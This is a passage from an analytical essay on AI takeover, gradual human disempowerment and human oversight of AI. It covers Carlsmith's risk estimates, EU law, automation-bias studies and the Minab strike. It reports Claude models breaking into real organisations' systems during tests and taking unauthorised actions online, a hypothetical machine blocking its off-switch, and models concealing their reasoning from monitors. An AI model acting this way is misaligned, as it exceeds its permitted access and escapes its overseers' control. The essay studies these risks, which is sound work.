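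The best-known opposing case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. After a method is invented, companies must turn it into products, and customers must reorganise their work around those products. Electric motors were on sale for decades before they made factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially in uses where mistakes can kill people.

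They also think that discussions of superintelligence focus too much on intelligence and too little on power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People get most of their power from tools, institutions and accumulated knowledge. A machine that outperforms an unaided person may have no great advantage over a team of people with good software.

Later evidence supports the claim that adoption is slow across the economy. Dean Ball observes that AI has caused far less unemployment than believers in rapid change would have predicted, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The claim is weaker inside AI companies. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and a company that makes a model can adopt it without waiting for hospitals or regulators. Bales's first feedback loop would operate in these companies, so slow adoption by courts and clinics offers little protection against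 it.

A technology that spreads slowly can still become indispensable, as electricity did. Few cities could now manage without it for a month. The comparison with electricity therefore makes a sudden AI takeover seem less likely, but it does much less to rule out gradual disempowerment, which could take fifty years.

### Would AI seek power, or receive it?

The usual reason for expecting AI to seek power is that money, computing capacity and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. A system that pursues goals would then have a reason to acquire these things even if nobody had told it to, like the war machine that blocked its off-switch in order to win.

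How much power an AI would seek depends on its goal. Bales compares two share-trading systems. One has to advise, within the next minute, whether to make a particular trade. The other has to make money, with no limit on how much or for how long. The second system could always use more resources, and might treat even slight human interference as an obstacle. Bales considers it an open question whether AI will develop unlimited goals like this, but he guesses that it will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will take precautions.

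Incidents in 2026 gave researchers some evidence about the way capable models pursue goals. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The company's search of 141,000 transcripts missed a fourth case. After finding it, the company widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

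The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently, with access to the transcripts and Anthropic's staff.

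Being told that the targets were simulated is a partial excuse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August, where that excuse does not apply. The institute, a government body that tests AI, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. All these models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, so the cases are weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer would see such behaviour.

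The models were trying to complete tasks that people had set them. Nothing suggests that they were pursuing lasting control of the systems they entered, let alone of the owners. But a takeover would not require a desire to rule. One part of a takeover scenario is that a capable system may ignore a boundary that blocks its goal, and the incidents make that part more believable.

The misconfigured tests also weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. The two expect a badly behaved system to fail in minor roles long before anyone trusts it with an important one. A careful hospital or bank would indeed try a system in minor roles first. In the tests, however, Claude got access to other organisations' computers by accident, without anyone deciding to trust it with that access. This happened during the kind of trial that is supposed to reveal bad behaviour before it can do harm.

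AI may not need to seek power if people keep handing it over. Companies and governments have ordinary reasons to do so, such as lower costs and faster decisions, and Bales lists this voluntary transfer among the main reasons AI might be well placed to gain more power.

### Does AI's gain have to be people's loss?

Most writing on AI takeover tries to show that AI could gain vast power and treats human disempowerment as the obvious result. Bales thinks this skips a step, because "power" has two meanings. *Power to* is the ability to do things. *Power over* is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, which lets her do more, and her patients benefit too. If she could give them orders, they would lose out because she would have power over them. The argument that any goal gives AI a reason to seek money and resources concerns only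 *power to*, so it does not follow directly that people would lose anything.

Bales then asks how the one might lead to the other, and distinguishes three things people could lose:

- Domination: AI holds illegitimate power over them.
- Incapacitation: they can no longer get what they need to build a good life.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity no longer influences the direction of civilisation.

An AI might want power over people to make them work for it or to stop them from switching it off. Both motives depend on AI having an intermediate level of ability, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system could not control people, and a very strong one might not try, because it would have little use for their labour and little to fear from them. If the zone exists, steadily improving AI should pass through it. But it may not exist, because any system able to subdue humanity might already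 be too strong to need to do so.

Even inside the zone, force might be a poor strategy for an AI. Countries often get more from their neighbours through trade than through war, because war is expensive and its outcome uncertain. If an AI attacked people, they could retaliate, perhaps with help from other AI systems, so paying them might be more prudent.

AI could also harm people without controlling them, by using up land, energy and materials that they need. This requires no Goldilocks zone, because a system with unlimited goals would use the resources however weak or useless people were. A system with modest goals would leave plenty for everyone, although a great many such systems might together have the same effect as one with unlimited goals.

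These doubts matter less for machine domination than they seem to, because Bales mainly asks when AI would actively exercise power over people. He grants that if AI systems ran the main military and economic systems and could ignore human interests, they would plausibly dominate people in Sparrow's sense, even if they never gave an order. Whether a powerful AI that trades with people dominates them therefore depends on why it trades. If it trades because people could otherwise hurt it, it does not dominate them, since they still have a check on it, but it does if it could enslave them at any time and simply finds trade more convenient.

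In Bales's most exotic case, humanity keeps the Earth, with weapons frightening enough to deter attack, while AI fills the rest of the galaxy. People would have almost no say in the future of civilisation as a whole, but no machine would rule them. This outcome could be acceptable to someone who objects to machine domination, but not to someone who wants humanity to direct the future.

Bales ends with ten claims that would make radical disempowerment likely, though not all ten have to be true. They include AI having unlimited goals, people being unable to control those goals, and force working better than cooperation. He concludes that the case for human disempowerment is fairly strong if the strongest assumptions about superintelligence hold, but that the arguments for those assumptions are speculative and the matter is unsettled.

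### Multiplying the premises

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of a similar chain of claims. In a report released in 2021 and updated in 2022, he divided the risk of an AI takeover by 2070 into six steps. He gave each step a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had come true, and multiplied the probabilities together. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same steps to its superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

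| Step, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build powerful AI that plans and acts | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
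| Some misaligned systems seek power over people, with serious effects | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| The problem grows until all of humanity is disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought powerful AI was more likely than Carlsmith did, and harder to align, yet multiplying their probabilities gives an overall risk about one twenty-fifth of his. By far the biggest difference is at the fifth step, the chance that misaligned AI would overcome everyone before people stopped it, where his figure is eight times theirs. They disagreed much less about whether anyone would build such AI.

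Small changes of opinion can have a large effect on such a product. If Carlsmith had rated his two 40% steps at 60%, his total would have risen from 5% to about 12%. The method may also push people towards low answers, because judging the fifth step properly means imagining a world in which misaligned AI has already done serious damage, and it is easy to think of today's world instead. The superforecasters put the probability of all six steps together at 1%, about five times the product of their separate answers, although a group's combined answers need not multiply exactly.

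*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a deeper complaint, that the report treats the task as avoiding a catastrophe rather than reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The framing matters because any outcome looks improbable when it depends on a long chain of conditions. If lasting safety required five independent achievements, each with a 90% chance of success, the chance of achieving all five would be only 59%. A forecaster who asks what must go right for people to be safe may therefore estimate a much higher risk than one who asks what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen.

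The Alignment Newsletter, which summarised research on AI safety, called Carlsmith's 5% a lower bound, because a takeover could happen even if one of his six assumptions is false. Its editor, Rohin Shah, put in his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later adjusted to about 4%. He said such differences are tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written when he changed jobs in November 2025, he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's entire future. This figure cannot be compared directly with the earlier one because it has no deadline or list of steps. He believed no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The most promising plan he knew of was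 to get lucky, or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem under great commercial and political pressure.

None of these numbers is an estimate of machine domination. Carlsmith counted only takeovers by misaligned AI, so he left out cases where people hand control to AI or where AI rules kindly. His sixth step is also unnecessary for someone who thinks machine rule is wrong in itself, because the wrong has already happened by the fifth.

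### Institutions that stop needing people

The gradual route does not require a machine that seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, economies and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, through actions such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think a less visible reason may matter more, which is that these institutions have always needed people in order to function.

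A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has had reasons to educate its citizens and to avoid provoking them too far. Even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse to shoot. The economy needs workers, whose wages make them customers. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the American economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. Ideas and customs need people to pass them on, so an ideology that destroys its followers usually disappears with them.

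AI could take over each of these roles. Suppose a government collects $800 billion a year in taxes from workers and $200 billion from companies. If a quarter of the workforce went on strike for a year, the government would lose $200 billion, a fifth of its income. Now suppose AI does most of the work, and companies pay $900 billion while workers pay $100 billion. The same strike would lose the government $25 billion, or 2.5% of its income. The government would have much less reason to listen to the strikers, even though their legal rights would be the same.

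Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, whose governments rely on income from oil or similar sources. These governments need little tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they tend to be less responsive to everyone else. AI could make many more countries resemble rentier states.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that healthy institutions can't be relied on to correct failing ones. If wages collapsed, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens who used to fund the government would then live on its payments, so it would gain power over them as they lost power over it. Companies would meanwhile use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation, and any firm or country that held back would risk losing to rivals that did not.

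People could grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. It compares this to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways have better means of expression than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Either form would count as machine domination if people could no longer undo it, and the paper argues that they might not be able to.

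The mechanism is plausible, but the historical evidence for it is only partial. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered its large oil reserves in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive a government's reduced need for taxes. Pensioners also vote and receive generous support in many countries, although states need little from them. But no country has yet been able to do without the contributions of nearly all its people. Norway still needs its people as workers and soldiers, and pensioners live among relatives whose work the state needs.

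People may also keep influence for a long time if they still do even a few essential jobs. During a US government shutdown in January 2019, a handful of air traffic controllers stayed off work, which disrupted flights around New York, and politicians ended the shutdown the same day. But when more than 11,000 controllers went on strike in 1981, Ronald Reagan dismissed them and kept planes flying with supervisors, military staff and the controllers who had stayed at work. Essential workers have leverage only while they are hard to replace, and AI would make replacing them easier.

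Another objection is to Kulveit and colleagues' description of today's institutions as "fairly aligned" with what people want. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions in the United States and concluded in 2014 that ordinary citizens had little independent influence when they disagreed with economic elites. Other scholars dispute their reading of the data. If Gilens and Page are right, AI might remove less popular influence than the argument supposes, but people would also start with less power to resist.

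### Deference in ordinary conversations

Researchers have begun to look for disempowerment among people who already use AI. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the other two authors had also helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They used AI models to classify the conversations, so that nobody had to read users' messages, and looked for three kinds of risk:

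- Claude might give the user false beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion.
- The user might leave moral judgements to Claude.
- The user might let Claude decide or carry out actions that ought to express the user's own values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rate for each of the other two was between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. When moderate cases are included, some risk was present in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

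The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened, and found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because a user who regrets following advice may never return to say so. They are also rough, because the classifiers made mistakes.

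In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because Claude had changed or because different people were using and rating it. Users rated the risky conversations more favourably than average, so a company that trained its models to win approval might encourage deference without intending to. However, a model that Anthropic uses to score possible answers neither strongly rewarded nor strongly discouraged disempowering ones when the researchers tested it.

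Deferring to Claude differs from being ruled by it, because the users could close the window and were free to ignore its advice. *Who's in Charge?* itself distinguishes disempowerment from the loss of a skill. Someone who relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars can still live by her own values.

One of the study's imaginary examples is more relevant to politics. A person who wants to protect a local forest is short of time, so she asks an AI to write her comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment does not express her real view. If most residents did the same, the council would be consulting the AI while believing that it had consulted the public. The study did not measure how often this happens, but it does reveal a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will have to prove itself before it influences important decisions. A patient can already ask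 a chatbot about her treatment, even though her hospital may test a system for years before using it.

### Would people take the power back?

Petr Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe a society that slides towards disaster without resisting. He thinks they extend present trends and include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People also respond to what they expect. If customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, fear of losing control to AI could produce strikes, new political parties, bans or violence well before any machine was able to rule. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", and thinks these reactions, as well as advanced AI itself, may cause the most serious disruptions.

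He is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and regulation at length. They argue that these defences weaken as institutions need people less, and that better surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it began. The disagreement is about timing. People have a good chance of succeeding if they resist while institutions still depend on their work and taxes, but if they wait until the loss is obvious, they may have no work or taxes left to withhold. The campaigns already under way to ban superintelligence suggest that some people will not wait.

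But a government that expects its rival to build superintelligence may hurry to build it first. Jedlička acknowledges that social reactions can speed up a technology as well as slow it down, and cites the atomic bomb, whose success brought military money into science. He does not estimate which reaction would be stronger, so his argument suggests that the future is less predictable, but not clearly that machine domination is less likely.

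To resist, people must also notice what is happening. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning reveals. This would be most dangerous in a takeover, where the system would have plans to conceal. In gradual disempowerment, the evidence could be public but spread across thousands of contracts and job cuts that nobody had examined together.

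So far, people have kept the ability to reverse what AI does. Anthropic could stop the models that broke into other companies' systems, and the users who called Claude "Master" could cancel their subscriptions, so neither the incidents nor the conversations are examples of lasting rule over a society, even on a small scale. Better evidence would come from institutions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and what fraction of major corporate decisions they mainly make. Those figures would measure how much people had delegated. Somebody would also have to switch the systems off for a while and see what stopped working, to find out whether people could still take back what they had delegated.

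## Whether human oversight keeps people in charge

Laws on AI most often answer the fear of machine rule with human oversight, meaning arrangements that let a person understand, supervise, override or stop an AI system. An overseer's job might be to correct the machine's mistakes, or to keep authority with people even when the machine is right. She can fail at the first and still do the second, so evidence about accuracy does not settle whether people remain in charge.

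### What European law requires

The best-known oversight rule is in the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee them must be able to:

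- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

This list doesn't require a person to approve each decision. A bank could let software refuse thousands of loans a day as long as somebody could step in. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the law can waive this second check in policing, border control and asylum, where someone could lose their freedom because of a false match.

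Article 14 mainly binds providers, the companies that develop the systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use them, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for dividing responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but only the employer decides how much time a caseworker has for each file.

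None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Freshfields explains that the technical standards that companies need to prove compliance would not be ready in time.

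Even then, the Act will generally cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. An employer could buy recruitment software in November 2027 and use it unaltered for years without Article 14 applying. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design doesn't change, and the original Act gave them until August 2030.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Its oversight duty is looser than Article 14's. Governments must ensure "adequate" transparency and oversight suited to the context and the risk, but the convention does not list what an overseer must be able to do. It is more specific about remedies. Where a system significantly affects human rights, people must have enough information to contest decisions that the system made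 or substantially informed, and a way to complain to an authority. The convention therefore relies more than Article 14 does on the people affected by a decision, and less on the overseer.

### Meaningful human control

The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and the convention excludes national defence. In debates about weapons, people use the term "meaningful human control" instead. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on British weapons. A year later, meaningful human control was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, but governments still have not agreed on a definition.

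"Meaningful human control" excludes control in name only, such as a soldier pressing a button whenever a light comes on. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to people, such as the presence of civilians, and somebody who understands the system must be able to take moral responsibility for what it does. A well-designed weapon might meet both conditions even if nobody is watching when it fires, and having a human operator does not guarantee that a weapon meets either.

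Liu and Xu also report a more practical definition, under which people have control if they can make informed choices in time to influence what the system does. It can be applied to almost any decision by asking whether the person knew enough, had enough time and could have changed the result.

### How well reviewers correct machines

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require human oversight. Some prohibit decisions made solely by a machine, some let officials depart from a machine's advice, and some require meaningful human input. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. He finds that the policies nonetheless make faulty software look legitimate, because an agency can point to the official who was supposed to catch the software's mistakes.

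An agency can easily avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody sign them. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. Schufa argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it.

Psychologists demonstrated automation bias long before today's AI. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues published an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid. Everyone's gauges worked perfectly, but the aid sometimes failed to report an event. Students without the aid responded to 97% of those events, and students with it to only 59%. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

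Experts do better, but they still make many more mistakes when an AI system's suggestions are wrong. In a German study from 2023, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

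Under Article 14, overseers are meant to stay aware of automation bias, but a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 suggests that awareness is a weak defence. All 44 doctors in the trial had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six invented cases with advice from ChatGPT, and the researchers had planted errors in three of the six pieces of advice given to one group. That group scored 73%, against 85% for the group given accurate advice. The trial was small, and the model it used, GPT-4o, is now well behind the best models.

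Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In experiments by Green and Yiling Chen, people predicted how likely criminal defendants were to reoffend or miss their trial. They did worse than risk-assessment software even when they could see its predictions. The software's advice also tended to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones.

A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. As AI improves, more tasks fall into the second group.

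As AI improves, its remaining mistakes could also become harder to catch. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Someone checking a machine that is nearly always right is also looking for something rare. The UK AI Security Institute found that frontier models now show less of their reasoning, which may give the checker less to go on. Few experiments isolate automation bias with the models of late 2026, so the current size of these effects is uncertain.

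*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes too far in saying there is no evidence that oversight works. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used software to detect fraud in unemployment claims. A later state review found that about 85% of some 40,000 accusations made by the software alone were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a person was involved. The two sets of claims may have differed in other ways, but human involvement probably prevented many false accusations. Even so, the error rate was still so high that no one should have been using the system.

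### An illustrative reviewer

An invented example shows why review can help in Michigan and do harm elsewhere. An AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks them all and corrects 20 of the mistakes, but she also overturns 5% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds about 48 new mistakes. The total number of mistakes rises from 50 to about 78.

The next table keeps the same reviewer, who catches 40% of mistakes and wrongly overturns 5% of correct decisions, and changes only the machine.

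| AI's mistakes per 1,000 decisions | Mistakes she catches | Correct decisions she overturns | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 |
| 111 | 44 | 44 | 111 |
| 50 | 20 | 48 | 78 |
| 10 | 4 | 50 | 56 |

She improves the results only if the machine is wrong more than about 11% of the time. With the best machine in the table, her involvement leads to more than five times as many mistakes, even though she is as good at her job as before.

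Counting mistakes treats them all as equally bad. Suppose the AI wrongly cuts off disabled people's income, while the reviewer wrongly grants benefits to people who do not qualify. She catches 20 mistakes of the first kind and makes about 48 of the second, so her work is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than 2.4 times as bad as a wrongful payment. Most people would probably say it is. An agency can also instruct her to overturn decisions only in one direction, or only when she has evidence the system lacked.

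### Reasons to keep her anyway

Someone who worries about machine domination may want a human reviewer even if she makes the results slightly worse. A claimant can tell her something the form had no field for. If she thinks the rule itself is producing an absurd result, she can report it. If she makes a mistake, the claimant knows who made the decision and can complain about her. A reviewer with real authority therefore addresses Weizenbaum's worry about unchallengeable machines, though with some loss of accuracy.

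Human oversight does not keep people in charge if the reviewer has no real chance to change anything. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule". If a reviewer has 300 files a day and needs her manager's permission to disagree with the software, claimants have nobody to argue with. She also has no say over policy. In the Dutch benefits affair, even a perfectly conscientious reviewer could have reversed only individual demands and could not have changed the harsh law behind them.

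Human oversight also fails if the overseer's main role is to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, but Uber had her spend hours watching a car that rarely needed her, and research on automation suggests people do that kind of job badly.

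### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media reported 182. The strike is a hard test of human oversight because the American armed forces keep people in the decision chain.

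The basic error is fairly well established. The school stood within what American analysts had recorded as a Revolutionary Guard compound. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed but nobody had adequately updated the intelligence record. Within two weeks, officials told reporters that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error.

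American forces were using the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps to plan strikes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the system helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven also used language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents.

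Accounts conflict over the AI's part in the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and other sources who said in March that human analysts were at fault. The compound had probably been on a target list that the military had compiled over decades and its lawyers had examined. People would normally have checked it again in the day or two before the strike. Albergotti suggests that AI might have prevented the disaster, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

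By September, reports put more blame on the software. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The earlier and later accounts are compatible, because people could have left a false record in a database and then trusted a recommendation that Maven based on it. The later account deserves more weight because it draws on a longer inquiry, but it too rests on findings the public cannot read.

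Three sources told CNN that the US military's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, people had the power to override the software and used it to dismiss a correct warning, which complicates any account of people deferring to a machine.

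Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The retired general David Petraeus also believes that a human made the final decision.

They are probably right, but that answers very little. By the practical definition of meaningful control, the person who approved the strike also needed to know what was there, and evidently did not. It is less clear whether there was enough time to check. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Spending half an hour on each would take 500 hours of work, or about 21 people on duty around the clock, which an army can provide. The software produced targets so quickly that careful checking required many people, and commanders chose how much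 checking to do.

Minab is therefore strong evidence that a person can make a decision while exercising almost no judgment. It doesn't show that machines had taken power from the people using Maven, who could have slowed down or stopped using it on any day. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are a reason for caution about Maven in general, but they explain little about Minab, because the reported failure was an old record of a fixed site, not a misread image.

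The public still does not know who approved the strike, how long that person had, whether anyone compared recent satellite images with older ones, or whether Claude summarised any document about the site. The military's Central Command received the investigation's findings in April, KEYT reports. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes pressure from Congress in July to publish them, but by late November the Pentagon still had not. One of the best arguments for keeping a human in the decision is that somebody then answers for it, yet nine months after the strike nobody had publicly done so.

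### Beyond a single reviewer

Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that the algorithm was appropriate for that kind of decision, and that evidence supported whatever human oversight the agency proposed. The public would then review the case, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. This reverses the burden of proof. Michigan would have had to show that its fraud software worked before accusing anyone, and an agency that wanted to use an AI whose decisions nobody could check would probably not get permission.

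Under the AI Act, public bodies and some companies will have to assess how a high-risk system might affect fundamental rights before they first use it, and describe their oversight arrangements. They will not have to prove that the arrangements work or win public approval. Public approval would not necessarily protect minorities, since a majority may vote for a system that mistreats them, as the Dutch parliament did with its benefits law.

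Agencies could get the evidence Green wants by planting mistakes for reviewers to find. Airports already insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to see whether screeners notice them. The invented ministry that automated its flood-defence grants could slip known errors into one draft in fifty and count how many its officials caught. This would also keep the officials alert, because errors would appear more often.

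A right of appeal uses human attention more efficiently than checking every decision. If the reviewer in the example sees only appeals, and these come from 40 of the 50 people whom the AI treated wrongly and 60 whom it treated correctly, she corrects 16 mistakes and adds 3. The total number of mistakes falls from 50 to 37, whereas checking all 1,000 decisions raised it to about 78. The people affected pick out likely mistakes for her, because they know things about their own lives that are missing from the system.

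But if only 5 of the 50 appeal, along with the same 60 others, she corrects 2 mistakes and adds 3, so the appeals do slightly more harm than good. Appeals therefore depend on people knowing that a machine was involved, learning the reasons for the decision and being able to make the effort. Article 26 will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. That notice alone would not have helped the Dutch parents, who needed to know the reasons for the decisions.

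People killed in a strike cannot appeal, so weapons need checks before a strike and consequences after one. Hudson (2026), in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. Some targeting experts would add more automation, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and refer anything odd to a person. That might well have revealed the school in Minab, but officials reportedly ignored alerts that might also have revealed it. A warning would be harder to ignore if the system did not release a target until a named officer had examined a current image of it. The software could then delay a strike but never order one, and commanders could still change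 the rule if they were willing to do so on the record.

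## Whether the scenario distracts from nearer harms

The parents whom the Dutch tax authority ruined and the families bereaved in Minab did not have to wait for superintelligence. Many critics of the AI industry think that talk of future machine rule makes it harder to help people like them. This distraction objection can mean at least four things:

- The scenario takes up public attention.
- It takes money and researchers.
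- It misdirects the law.
- It helps AI companies by making their products seem powerful and inevitable.

Critics often make all four claims at once, but each needs its own evidence, and some may be true even if others are false.

### The complaints in the critics' words

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of language models. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, warning against being distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They wanted action on the exploitation of workers, the surge in synthetic media and the concentration of power. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote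 the 2021 paper, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

That June the scientific journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It compared such talk to "a magician's sleight of hand", a phrase quoted in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), a Cambridge philosopher's reply. The editorial also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

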